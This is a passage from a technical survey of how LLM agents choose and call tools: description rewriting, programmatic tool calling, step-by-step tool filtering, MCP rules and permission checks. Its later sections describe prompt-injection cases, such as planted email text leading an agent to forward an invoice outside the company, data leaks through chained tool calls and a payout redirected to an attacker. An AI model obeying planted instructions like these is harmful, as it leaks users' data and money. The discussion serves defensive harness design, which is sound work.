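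Trace-Free+ trains a model to write better tool descriptions, using improved descriptions of 991 tools as examples. Many of the early examples include a summary of what happened when an agent used the tool. Later examples increasingly leave this out, so the model has to learn to write a good description from the original description and schema alone. For a tool described only as "Get Walk Score", the trained model added the valid ranges for latitude and longitude and explained that two options accept only the value 1.

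Guo and colleagues tested the method on tools not in the training data, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The table compares the method with the original descriptions and with a simpler rewrite by a language model that followed general guidelines. Each figure is the share of requests in which every step succeeded.

| Requests | Original | Simple rewrite | Trace-Free+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
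| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5% | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| Film database | 49.5% | 58.0% | 74.9% |
| Spotify | 34.9% | 45.7% | 49.3% |

The simple rewrite achieved much of the gain on StableToolBench, so it is sensible to try it first. In these tests, the agent received the correct tool's output after each step even if it had chosen the wrong tool. Guo and colleagues removed that help when they added up to 150 tools to the list. Trace-Free+ then raised success by an average of 61% relative to the original descriptions, and performance dropped 29% less as the list grew. About 90% of the added tools were random ones from other categories, so the test is weaker evidence for lists full of similar tools.

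Newer models gained less on a different benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where Trace-Free+ added 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method can also invent restrictions that the tool doesn't have, and Guo and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. An agent that followed such a restriction might avoid a call that would have worked.

*JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead improves a particular catalogue using example requests whose correct calls are known. It runs the agent on a small batch of examples and compares the agent's calls with the correct ones. A language model then proposes changes to the system prompt and to the descriptions involved in the mistakes. JTPRO keeps the changes only if they improve the results on that batch and the new version does at least as well as the best earlier one on a separate set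 of examples.

In one case, the agent confused `get_all_countries` with `get_countries_list`, so JTPRO added a rule to each description reserving the second tool for requests about investing. It also moves rules that many tools share, such as date formats, into the system prompt so that tool definitions don't repeat them. It does not merge tools, because other software in a working system may depend on their names and parameters.

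The table shows the share of requests for which the model chose the right tool and filled in every parameter correctly, with about 1,000 tools from the ToolACE dataset. The middle column is for GEPA, an existing method for improving prompts.

| Model | Original | GEPA | JTPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.2% | 60.3% | 63.6% |
| o3-mini | 51.3% | 58.7% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 67.8% | 73.6% |

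The test set had only 121 requests, so GPT-5's gain of 11 points amounts to about 14 requests. On another dataset, which had 1,138 tools and needed about three calls at once for each request, GPT-5 improved from 28.8% to 33.6%. Most of that gain came from better parameters rather than better tool choices. Ghoshal and colleagues checked the calls without running them and did not test tasks in which one call depends on the result of another.

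Gillespie and Perry added examples, tags and more detail to the definitions in their catalogue. This changed F1 by less than 1 point when the model chose among single tools, but raised it by 4.2 points when the model chose among all 110 bundles. A developer with a grouped catalogue may therefore get more from improving the group descriptions than the descriptions of single tools.

Better descriptions may have helped less with their catalogue because many requests had several valid tools. An agent can learn from a better description that a tool needs a full title or accepts only certain dates, but not whether a user who wants to "email the team" prefers Gmail or Outlook. It has to learn that from the user's settings or by asking.

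## Calling tools through code

The controller in Xu and colleagues' test saved many tokens by following a fixed chain of calls, but a developer had to write that chain in advance. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program for the task at hand. The program calls the tools, processes their results and passes only its output to the model. This saves the most tokens when the results are long. It does not by itself shorten a long list of tool definitions, so large catalogues also need a way for the model to look tools up.

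The idea of calling tools through code goes back to CodeAct, which *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested on 17 models. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tool calls, code was the best or joint best of three formats for 12 models. A GPT-4 model from 2023 solved 74% of these tasks with code and at most 54% with the other formats, and it needed about two fewer turns with code. When each task needed only one call, code was best for just 8 of the 17 models. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from loops and variables, which let a program make many calls and pass results between them.

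### One program for 20 people's expenses

In an example from Anthropic, a manager asks which members of a 20-person team went over their travel budget last quarter. The agent has tools to list the team, fetch one person's expenses and look up the budget for a job level. With ordinary tool calls, more than 2,000 expense lines enter the context, and the model has to add them up and compare the totals with the budgets.

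With programmatic tool calling, the model can write a program like this simplified one:

```python
team = await get_team_members("engineering")
over_budget = []

for person in team:
    budget = await get_budget_by_level(person["level"])
    lines = await get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(line["amount"] for line in lines)
    if spent > budget["travel_limit"]:
        over_budget.append((person["name"], spent))

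print(over_budget)
```

Anthropic's service runs the program in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to anything outside it. When the program calls `get_expenses`, it pauses and the service sends the harness a request to run the tool. The harness runs it and returns the result to the program instead of the model. The model receives only what the program prints at the end, here the names and totals of the two or three people over budget.

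Calling tools through code reduced average token use from 43,588 to 27,297, or by 37%, on what Anthropic calls complex research tasks. Accuracy also rose by 3 to 5 points on two tests, but Anthropic does not give the number of tasks.

A program also saves time, because the model doesn't have to run again after every result. Anthropic counts at least 19 fewer runs for 20 calls, compared with an agent that makes one call at a time. Many models can also reduce the number of runs by requesting several calls in one response, but all 2,000 lines would still enter the context.

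The model can also miss problems in data it never sees. Like Anthropic's own version, the program above adds up every line that `get_expenses` returns. If one line were for a laptop, the program would count it as travel and might wrongly report someone as over budget. A model that read the lines might notice the laptop.

### Savings on results and on definitions

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* distinguishes the tokens used by intermediate results from those used by tool definitions. Suppose a user wants to attach the transcript of a two-hour meeting to a customer's record. With ordinary calls, the model reads the transcript and then writes it out again as a parameter of the next call, which could add 50,000 tokens. A program can pass the transcript directly from one tool to the other. The number of tokens saved depends on how long the results are, so it can be just as large with three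 tools as with 3,000.

For a large catalogue, saving tokens on tool definitions matters more, but writing code does not do this automatically, because the model still needs to know a function's name and parameters before it can write a call. Anthropic suggests storing each definition in its own file so that the model can browse the folders and open only the files it needs. In Anthropic's illustrative example, this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

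Tool search can do the same job. Anthropic recommends tool search for long definitions and programmatic calls for long results, and a developer can use both. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar combination, but the model has to load any deferred tools before it starts a program, because a running program can't search for them.

### Cloudflare's Code Mode

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, introduced its version, Code Mode, in September 2025. Varda and Pai explain in *Code Mode* that the system turns MCP tools into functions the model can call from TypeScript, a form of JavaScript. At first it loaded every function's definition into the context, so it saved tokens on results but not on definitions.

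A second post from 2026, Carey's *Code Mode*, describes a server that covers Cloudflare's entire API, which has more than 2,500 endpoints (separate operations). Offering each one as a tool would take 1.17 million tokens, more than a one-million-token context window can hold. The server instead offers two tools, `search` and `execute`, which each accept a short JavaScript program. Their definitions take about 1,000 tokens together.

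In Carey's example, a user asks the agent to protect a website from DDoS attacks, which flood a site with traffic. After reading Cloudflare's documentation to learn which protections it needs, the agent makes four calls:

1. It calls `search` with a program that picks out endpoints whose addresses contain terms such as `rulesets`. The server returns ten.
2. It calls `search` again to read part of one endpoint's schema and find the exact names of the rule types.
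3. It calls `execute` with a program that lists the website's existing rules.
4. It calls `execute` again to fetch the settings of the relevant rules.

The full API description stays on the server, so adding more endpoints does not lengthen the two definitions. Search results and program output still take up space in the context. The search in this example matches words, so the agent could miss an endpoint with an unexpected name. Carey does not report how often agents complete their tasks this way.

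*Beyond Plain MCP* tests a similar design on a small scale. In the experiment where 2,000 definitions overflowed the context window, the same Qwen model completed nine of the ten tasks when it could search for tools and call them from code. It used about 14,000 tokens per task. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from calling tools from code, because search alone would also have kept most definitions out of the context.

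### Accuracy on 309 tasks

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* compares ordinary tool calls with calls made through code on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, using 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Code was at least as accurate for 11 of them. The table shows eight of the 14 models.

| Model | Ordinary calls | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
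| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra each gained 10.6 points, partly because they started from unusually low scores. With code, they scored about as well as GPT-4o did with ordinary calls. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 5 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

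GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini scored much lower with code because they often wrote a backslash and the letter n where the program needed a line break, and Python rejected the program. The test scored a program that failed to run as wrong and did not let the model correct it. A real agent could read the error and try again, so these models might lose less in practice. The other 11 models averaged 78.0% with ordinary calls and 82.3% with code.

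The functions in this test are stand-ins that return only the arguments they receive. One task asks for the circumference of a circle and then the perimeter of a square whose sides have that length. Since the first function doesn't return the circumference, the model's program has to calculate it. The test therefore measures whether models call the right functions with the right arguments, but not how well their programs handle real results, which is where code should help most.

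Code had a clear advantage when a task needed a very large number of independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 reliably made all of its ordinary calls when a task needed up to 70, but never when it needed 100. With code, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 either way. Code required longer instructions, so it used fewer tokens than ordinary calls only when a task needed more than about 26 calls.

### Accuracy with 128 tools

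A smaller test in the same study measured the effect of a longer tool list. The models did 31 tasks with only the relevant functions and again with 128 functions in total. The added functions came from unrelated subjects. The study also tried a version in which the model browsed files to find its tools. These are the averages across all 14 models:

| Method | Relevant tools only | 128 tools | Change (points) |
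|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls | 83.6% | 81.3% | −2.3 |
| Code | 72.6% | 78.1% | +5.5 |
| Browsing files | 54.4% | 22.4% | −32.0 |

The 5.5-point gain is weak evidence that calling tools through code handles long lists better. Code was still less accurate than ordinary calls with 128 tools, and almost all the gain came from the three models with the line-break problem. The other 11 improved by only 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that the extra definitions helped some models identify the right function.

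The 2.3-point loss for ordinary calls is also small, less than one task per model. The added functions were unrelated to the tasks, so the test does not show whether code would help a model choose between several tools that all send email.

Every model did worse at browsing files when there were 128 tools. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's folder of definitions, but it doesn't rule the method out. Browsing was already much less accurate than ordinary calls when only the relevant tools were present, so this setup may have been hard to use. A developer should check that the agent can find its tools before measuring how many tokens the method saves.

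### Describing what a tool returns

When a model writes a program to call tools, it usually has to decide what to do with a result before seeing it, whereas with ordinary calls it can read the result first. For example, if `get_expenses` stores each sum under `cost` instead of `amount`, the program above will fail.

*Beyond Plain MCP* tested how much it matters whether function definitions describe what tools return, using 119 tasks and 42 made-up tools. In one version, the definitions described what each tool returned, including the field names. In another, they identified the result only as a list or a set of named fields.

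| Model | Ordinary calls | Code, results not described | Code, results described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% |

Gemma and Nemotron did better with ordinary calls than with code when the tool definitions did not describe what the tools return. When the definitions included those descriptions, all three models did better with code, although Gemma's gain was small enough to be due to chance. Code with descriptions also used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than ordinary calls.

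The study used handwritten descriptions refined on similar tasks, so descriptions from public MCP servers may help less. Its 119 tasks also came from only 21 templates. Still, the drops for Gemma and Nemotron are large, and Anthropic and OpenAI both advise developers to document what their tools return. OpenAI recommends using only ordinary calls for a tool if the format of its results is not known in advance.

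### Tasks that need a decision after each call

Code suits tasks in which the model can plan the steps before it sees the results. If the model has to judge each result before choosing the next call, the program has to stop after every step and saves no turns.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports results from internal tests on two benchmarks. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, calling tools through code cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with one or two calls in sequence per turn, it raised the cost by about 8%, again without changing accuracy.

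OpenAI added programmatic tool calling with GPT-5.6 and recommends it for well-defined work that doesn't need the model's judgement between steps. It advises ordinary calls for single lookups, searches where each result affects the next query, and actions that change data or need approval.

### Reviewing a program's actions

A reviewer who sees only a request to run a program may not know what the program will do. It could send one email or 500, depending on data it hasn't fetched yet, or it might send email only if a condition in the middle of the code is met. If one approval covers the whole program, the reviewer has the same problem as when approving a setup script on the command line.

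However, the harness can still check each call after the program is approved. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions, every call to a developer's own function goes through the harness. The request contains the tool's name, the arguments and a `caller` field that identifies the program making the call. The harness can log the call, refuse it or ask a person to approve it, just as it can with an ordinary call. OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments and permissions every time, even when the program runs on OpenAI's own service.

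Developers can also use the `allowed_callers` setting to decide which tools a program may call. For example, an agent could call `search_email` from code but `send_email` only through an ordinary call. Anthropic describes the setting as guiding Claude, so the harness should also check the `caller` field and refuse any call to `send_email` that comes from a program.

A person asked to approve a call may not answer before it times out. In Anthropic's version, a call fails inside the program if no result arrives within about four minutes, and Claude usually tries it again. Suppose the call sends an email. If the harness was still waiting for approval, the reviewer could get a second request for the same email. If the tool was slow, the retry could send the email a second time, unless the tool or the harness recognises the duplicate.

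Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a system that allows more time for approval. When a program reaches an action that needs approval, the system stops the program and shows a person the action and its arguments. If the person approves, the system restarts the program from the beginning, reuses the saved results of earlier calls instead of repeating them, and then carries out the approved action.

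Rejecting the action ends the program but does not undo what it has already done. If a program updates 12 customer records and the reviewer rejects the 13th update, the first 12 changes remain. Cloudflare offers a separate rollback, but it can reverse an action only if a developer has written a way to undo it. For such a task, the reviewer would do better to see the full list of planned changes before the program makes any.

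These checks also depend on where the program runs. With the server in Carey's post, the program runs on Cloudflare's side, so the user's harness can check the call to `execute` and its code, but not each request the program makes. The user can still limit the agent by choosing its permissions when connecting to the server. Even where the harness can check every call, a program that makes 500 calls could overwhelm a person who has to approve each one.

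### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox limits what a program can reach besides its tools. OpenAI runs each program in a new environment with no general file system, no direct network access and no way to start other programs. Cloudflare's sandbox also blocks direct internet access by default and keeps passwords and access keys outside. When the program calls a tool, software outside the sandbox adds the key to the request, so the program never receives the key and can't print or send it.

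A sandbox does not make the tools safe. A program without internet access can still leak a private file by calling `read_file` and then `send_email`, because the harness carries out both calls outside the sandbox. Keeping access keys outside the sandbox also doesn't protect a password in a document that a tool returns to the program.

Tool results can also contain hostile text. If the model's program runs that text as code, an attacker may gain control of the program and any tools it can call. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, found that running tools through code saved tokens and time but created more ways to attack the system. The sandbox can limit the damage to the developer's computer, but it can't determine whether the agent should send a particular email or delete a record.

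## Changing the available tools at each step

A harness can also change which tools the model may choose during a task. An agent that has to find an email and reply to it doesn't need a sending tool until it has written a draft. In one test, showing only the tool needed next raised success from 83% to 99%, but the filter used information that was almost the answer itself. Changing the list at every step also breaks the prompt cache, so some systems keep every definition in the context and restrict only which tools the model may pick.

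### Relevant, executable and needed now

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, propose a method called Causal Minimal Tool Filtering. It gives each tool a contract made up of two sets. R is the information the tool requires, and E is the information it produces. The state s is what the agent has so far, and the goal g is what it must have to finish. Running tool i changes the state to:

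s ∪ Eᵢ

The task is complete when the state contains everything in the goal (g ⊆ s). Planning programs have described actions by their conditions and effects since STRIPS in 1971.

A tool is relevant if its name or description relates to the request, which is roughly what a retriever measures. It is executable if the agent already has everything the tool requires (Rᵢ ⊆ s). It is needed now if it is also the first tool in a shortest sequence leading from s to g. The filter shows the model only the tool that is needed now.

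### Moving a dentist appointment

Suppose a user asks an agent to "move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM". The agent starts with a date, an event description and a new time, and the goal is `event_updated`. The table compares four calendar tools at this point, with slightly simplified contracts.

| Tool | Requires | Produces | Relevant | Executable | Needed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_events` | date, description | `event_id` | yes | yes | yes |
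| `update_event` | `event_id`, new time | `event_updated` | yes | no | no |
| `create_event` | date, description, new time | `event_created` | yes | yes | no |
| `delete_event` | `event_id` | `event_deleted` | yes | no | no |

The filter finds the tool to show as follows:

1. It checks whether the state already contains the goal. If so, the task is finished and it shows nothing.
2. It tries every executable tool on paper, adding what the tool would produce to the state. It runs nothing.
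3. It repeats this from each new state, skipping any state it has already seen, until one contains the goal.
4. It looks back at the sequence of tools that led there and shows the model only the first one.
5. After the model has called that tool, it updates the real state and starts again.

Here the shortest sequence is `search_events` followed by `update_event`. The model's tool list contains only `search_events` until the model has an event identifier, and then only `update_event`. The list never includes `create_event`, which would leave the user with two appointments if the model called it.

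The filter can also avoid risky tools. It then picks the sequence with the lowest total of:

Σ cost + λ × Σ risk

A larger λ makes it choose a longer sequence to avoid a dangerous step. In the main experiments, every tool had a cost of one and risk had no effect, so it chose the shortest sequence.

### Results on 102 tasks

Babu and Iyer tested the filter on 102 calendar, email and file tasks with 100 made-up tools that returned prepared results. These are the averages for four models:

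| What the model sees | Tools per step | Success | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Ten chosen by keyword | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Five chosen by keyword | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Every executable tool | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Every tool on the shortest path | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Only the tool needed now | 1.0 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

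The 99% result is weak evidence of how well the filter would work elsewhere. Each task has a single correct sequence of tools, and the filter finds it from hand-written contracts that fit that sequence. With one tool on the list, the model only has to fill in the parameters. The harness also gave the model the exact state at every step. In a real product, someone would have to write the contracts, turn each request into a goal and work out from the tools' results what the agent now has. The test shows how the filter performs when all of these steps are done correctly.

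The gain in accuracy also came from only two models. Nova 2 Pro Preview improved from 83% to 100%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 48% to 94%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite already completed every task with all 100 tools visible. For Claude Sonnet 4, the main benefit was a drop from 24,858 tokens per task to 1,819.

With the full tool list, Nova 2 Lite made an average of 1.10 wrong calls per task but still finished every task. Many of these calls were probably harmless, because the benchmark counts any departure from the intended sequence as wrong.

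Success was 18 points lower when the agent was given only the executable tools than when it was given all the tools, even though the shorter list always included the right next tool and left out about 94 others. Babu and Iyer attribute the drop to executable tools that don't advance the goal, but the full list contained those tools too, so the result is still hard to explain.

Showing all the tools on the path at once worked as well as showing them one at a time. A harness that can determine the path could therefore show those few tools at the start and keep the list unchanged.

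### How often risky tools are visible

*ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested the same filter on a larger scale, with seven models and catalogues of 25, 100 and 250 tools. It also counted the risky tools visible to the model at each step, such as those that send, delete or share something, and added up the counts across all steps. A premature action is a call made before the task or its authorisation is ready for it.

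| What the model sees | Success | Risky tools shown, per task | Premature actions, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 32.1% | 206.87 | 0.04 |
| Five chosen by keyword | 22.1% | 7.22 | 0.87 |
| Every executable tool | 24.0% | 41.31 | 0.00 |
| Only the tool needed now | 85.7% | 0.71 | 0.00 |

The fall from 206.87 to 0.71 mostly reflects the length of the tool list, which averaged 125 tools without the filter and about one with it. The benchmark also defines a more useful measure, how often a risky tool is visible before the agent has the required authorisation or confirmation, but the published results don't include it.

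Showing the agent fewer risky tools did not always make it safer. The keyword lists included 97% fewer risky tools than the full list, but premature actions were more than 20 times as common. This is probably because a request to send something matches the sending tool but shares fewer words with the tools for the earlier steps, so those tools drop off the list.

The filter's results also varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed every task with it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 62% and made 1.17 wrong calls per task. Babu and Iyer attribute this to errors in tool selection, but that can't fully explain the failures when the list has just one tool. Badly formed calls or wrong arguments seem more likely causes, and a filter wouldn't fix either.

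### What a changing list costs

Any change to the tool definitions invalidates the cache for the whole prompt, so a filter that changes the tool list at every step can raise the cost even if it reduces the number of tokens.

Take the 55,000 tokens of definitions in Anthropic's five-server example and a task of 20 requests, in which messages and results grow by 2,000 tokens per request. Suppose the filter shows one 1,000-token definition at a time and changes it for every request. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the input costs are:

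| | Fixed list, cached | One tool at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 1,520,000 | 440,000 |
| Cost of definitions | $0.76 | $0.16 |
| Cost of messages and results | $0.48 | $3.36 |
| Total | $1.24 | $3.52 |

The filter processes 71% fewer tokens but costs almost three times as much. For a task of two requests, the filter would cost about $0.06, compared with $0.60 for the fixed list, unless the definitions were still cached from a recent task. Babu and Iyer's token counts don't reflect this effect, because their models received a summary of the state instead of the growing conversation.

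### Restricting the choice without removing definitions

Manus, a general-purpose agent, averages about 50 tool calls per task, so a broken cache is expensive. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) explains that Manus's developers tried loading tools on demand and decided against adding or removing them during a task. One reason was cost, since uncached input to Claude Sonnet was then ten times the price of cached input. For Claude Fable 5.2, the ratio is now 40. The other reason was that the model became confused when earlier calls referred to tools no longer in the list, and it then wrote malformed calls or invented tools. Ji gives no figures for either problem.

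Manus instead keeps all the definitions in place and uses masking. Before a model writes each token, it gives every possible token a score. Masking lowers the scores of forbidden tokens so far that the model can't pick them. Suppose the model would choose `update_event` with probability 0.6, `search_events` with 0.3 and `read_event` with 0.1. If the harness masks `update_event`, the other two probabilities rise proportionally to 0.75 and 0.25.

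Manus gives related tools the same name prefix, such as `browser_` or `shell_`. A tool's name usually spans several tokens, so the harness can start the model's reply with a tool call that already includes one of these prefixes, which limits the model to that group. The harness can also start a call but stop before the tool's name, so that the model has to use some tool. Fixed rules determine what is allowed at each point. For instance, Manus has to answer a new user message before it acts.

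Developers who use a commercial model usually can't change token scores, but OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting has a similar effect while keeping the full list of tools in the prompt. It also lets the developer choose whether the model may call a tool or must call one. The setting is one form of the `tool_choice` parameter. In *Problem with tool_choice causing caching issues*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asks how to change `tool_choice` without losing the entire cache. The complaint doesn't mention `allowed_tools`, but it is a good reason to check the number of cached tokens the service reports before relying on the setting.

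Masking doesn't shorten the prompt, because the model still reads the definitions of tools it can't use. If the model must call a tool and the rules have excluded the right one, it will call a wrong one.

A later version of Manus avoids most of these problems by showing the model few tools. Schmid's *Context Engineering for AI Agents* describes a stable list of about 20 core tools, with MCP tools reached through the command line. The list never has to change, but command-line permissions then matter much more.

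### What an MCP server may change

The Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026 does not allow tool servers to adjust their own lists as a task progresses. A server's list may change over time and may depend on the caller's permissions, but it must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request.

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind this rule, gives the example of a database server. Under earlier versions, the server could start with a `connect_database` tool and add `query` and `list_tables` once the agent had connected. It now has to list all three from the start. The agent still has to connect first, because `query` and `list_tables` require a `connection_id` parameter, which `connect_database` returns. If the model calls `query` without a valid ID, the server returns an error with an instruction to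 connect first.

Under the old arrangement, harnesses couldn't reuse a tool list because they couldn't identify which servers might change theirs. If an agent started ten subagents that each used the same five servers, the harness had to fetch 50 lists. Under the new rule, it can fetch five and share them. Servers now also return tools in a stable order, which helps keep prompt caches intact when a harness reconnects (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

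Under this rule, a server that follows the new version can't use a design such as Amazon Prime Video's, in which calling `find_tools` makes the server replace its tool list. The harness can still change which tools the model sees, because the specification doesn't limit which of a server's tools the harness shows it.

The harness is also better placed to do the filtering, since it has access to the whole conversation and the tools from every server. But it would have to supply the contracts itself. An MCP definition describes a tool's parameters and sometimes its output, but has no field for what the tool changes or what has to happen before the tool is called. Alexander notes that even the link between one tool's output and another's input has to be inferred from names and descriptions.

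### Choosing again as the plan develops

A harness can learn which tool tends to come next from examples instead of contracts. *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling* (Patel, Belli and colleagues, 2025) presents a retriever that runs before every step and uses the request and the calls already in the plan. One version groups similar past requests and counts which tools followed which. The other, which usually performed better, trains a small classifier to predict the next tool.

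In one example, the user wants the agent to summarise a PDF, add the summary to some notes and email the file to a professor. The plan so far opens the file and summarises it. A retriever given only the request suggests those two tools again, or ending the plan. A retriever given only the last call spreads its suggestions over seven tools. The new retriever suggests adding to the notes, looking up the email address and writing the email.

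The new retriever did best at every plan length, and its lead over a retriever that sees only the request was larger in long plans. The table shows how often each retriever's first suggestion was right.

| What the retriever uses | 2-step plans | 5-step plans | 9-step plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request only | 50.0% | 21.7% | 12.9% |
| The last call only | 44.6% | 53.7% | 50.6% |
| The request and all earlier calls | 96.3% | 88.5% | 85.1% |

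Few plans were fully correct, even with better suggestions. On the same tasks, the small model Qwen3 4B chose the right function 80.7% of the time with the new retriever and 59.6% without one, but the share of plans with no mistake in any function or parameter rose only from 5.0% to 16.9%. The models wrote each plan without running any tools, so the test doesn't show how well the retriever would work after an unexpected result.

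The retriever needs many examples. Accuracy levelled off at around 10,000 examples, and the classifier did much worse with fewer than 1,000. A newly connected MCP server has no examples.

### Removing tools that are no longer needed

An agent that searches for tools over a long conversation gradually fills its tool list. *MemTool* (Lumer, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of removing tools from the list over 100 consecutive requests, with 5,000 MCP servers to search and a limit of 128 visible tools. In the first, the agent searches for tools and removes them itself. In the second, one separate model call removes old tools and another finds new ones, and the agent has to work with the resulting list. In the third, a separate call removes tools, but the agent does the searching.

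The table shows completion scores for each method. The first column gives the average number of tools left three turns after a peak when the model removed tools itself.

| Model | Tools left | Model removes and searches | Separate calls do both | Separate removal, model searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 7 | 90% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 88% | 83% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 | 84% | 78% | 81% |
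| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 80% | 66% | 75% |
| Llama 3 70B | 123 | 72% | 71% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 124 | 59% | 82% | 83% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely removed tools and reached the limit within 20 requests. A separate removal step raised its score by more than 20 points. But GPT-4.1 did better when it kept 48 tools than when the harness cut its list to about seven. This suggests that leftover tools did little harm until the list was full and the agent could no longer add tools it needed. Many models also removed very few tools unless the system prompt stated how many they had.

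Differences of a few points mean little because the models are older, each had a single run of 100 requests, and another model scored the answers. Each removal also changes the tool list, which invalidates the cache and may cost more than leaving a few unused tools in place.

Xu and colleagues' benchmark suggests how much a newer model could gain from having tools removed at the right time. Cutting the list to the necessary tools after the first useful call raised success by 4.9 points, with an interval of 2.6 to 7.0. A real system would probably gain less, because the test harness was given the right tools in advance. They also compared cutting the list with switching to another model. Each of the 21 configurations had at least one available switch that cutting the list did not clearly beat.

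### When the filter is wrong

A model that picks the wrong tool from a long list can try another, but if a filter has hidden the right tool, the model may be unable to continue. This risk grows with the length of the task. If a filter keeps the right tool 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it does so at all 50 steps of a task is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

The dentist example could go wrong even with accurate contracts. Suppose the search finds two dentist appointments tomorrow, one for the user and one for their child. The filter records that the agent has an `event_id`, but not whether it is the right one. It then shows only `update_event`, so the agent can't open the two events to compare them. If the search finds nothing, the filter may keep offering `search_events` until the task runs out of steps. The filter also never removes anything from its state, so it can't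 record that an identifier has stopped working because someone deleted the event.

Filters learned from examples can fail too. The version of Patel and colleagues' retriever that groups past requests lowered Qwen3 4B's function-selection accuracy from 83.5% to 64.7% on a set of everyday tasks whose steps are mostly independent.

Babu and Iyer suggest adding fallback tools when a call fails, when the state is uncertain or when the filter finds no path to the goal. The recovery actions they list include retrying, checking a result, asking the user and giving up. Patel and colleagues suggest showing every tool when the retriever has low confidence. Neither team tested these ideas, although step-by-step filtering may be usable outside a benchmark only if the agent can recover from errors.

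MemTool's results favour letting the agent search for tools during a task. Five of the six models in the table scored higher this way than when separate calls fixed the list beforehand, with the same kind of separate removal step in both setups. A harness could always keep tool search and a tool for asking the user on the list, regardless of the filter's output. Both are useful in the dentist example, where the agent needs either a tool for reading events or an answer from the user.

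A less restrictive option is to recommend tools without hiding the rest. Patel and colleagues also tested this, and it did better than no recommendation on three of their four sets of tasks, though the smallest models did best when the other tools were absent. If the harness puts the recommendation at the end of the prompt, the tool definitions stay cached. The model can still use the other tools if the recommendation is wrong.

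Any fallback that shows more tools should leave permissions unchanged. If a failed search makes `delete_event` visible again, the harness still has to refuse calls to it unless the user has authorised a deletion.

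## Enforcing permissions outside the model

A model can still call a tool that the harness has hidden from it, so Anthropic tells developers to return an error if Claude calls a disabled one. To forbid a tool, the harness or the service that runs the tool has to check every call before carrying it out.

An instruction in the prompt can't replace a program that checks each tool call against a fixed rule. Even if the prompt says "Never email anyone outside the company", text that an attacker has planted in an email can lead the model to send such an email. The program gives the same result for a given call whatever the model has read.

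Three common software packages for building agents let developers choose which tools an agent has, but do not check by default whether the values in a particular call are permitted. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports this after examining the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. In a test with a simulated payment service, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The call was correctly formatted and used a tool the agent was meant to have. Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, refused it because the account was not on the operator's approved list.

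### Four checks on one email task

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Maria's March invoice and send it to the company's accounts team. One of the emails the agent reads contains planted instructions to forward the invoice to an outside address, and the model follows them.

The harness first checks the tool. This task may use `search_email`, `read_email` and `send_email`, so the harness refuses a call to `delete_email`.

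Next, it checks the arguments. *ToolFence* (2026) describes three kinds of argument: those fixed in advance, those that must come from the result of a named tool, and those the model may choose. Here the recipient is fixed as the accounts team, the attachment must come from a message that `search_email` found, and the model can word the email freely. ToolFence also limits the number of calls, so a rule could allow just one email. Any subagents need to share that limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of two subagents that may each buy one item and together buy two when the user wanted one.

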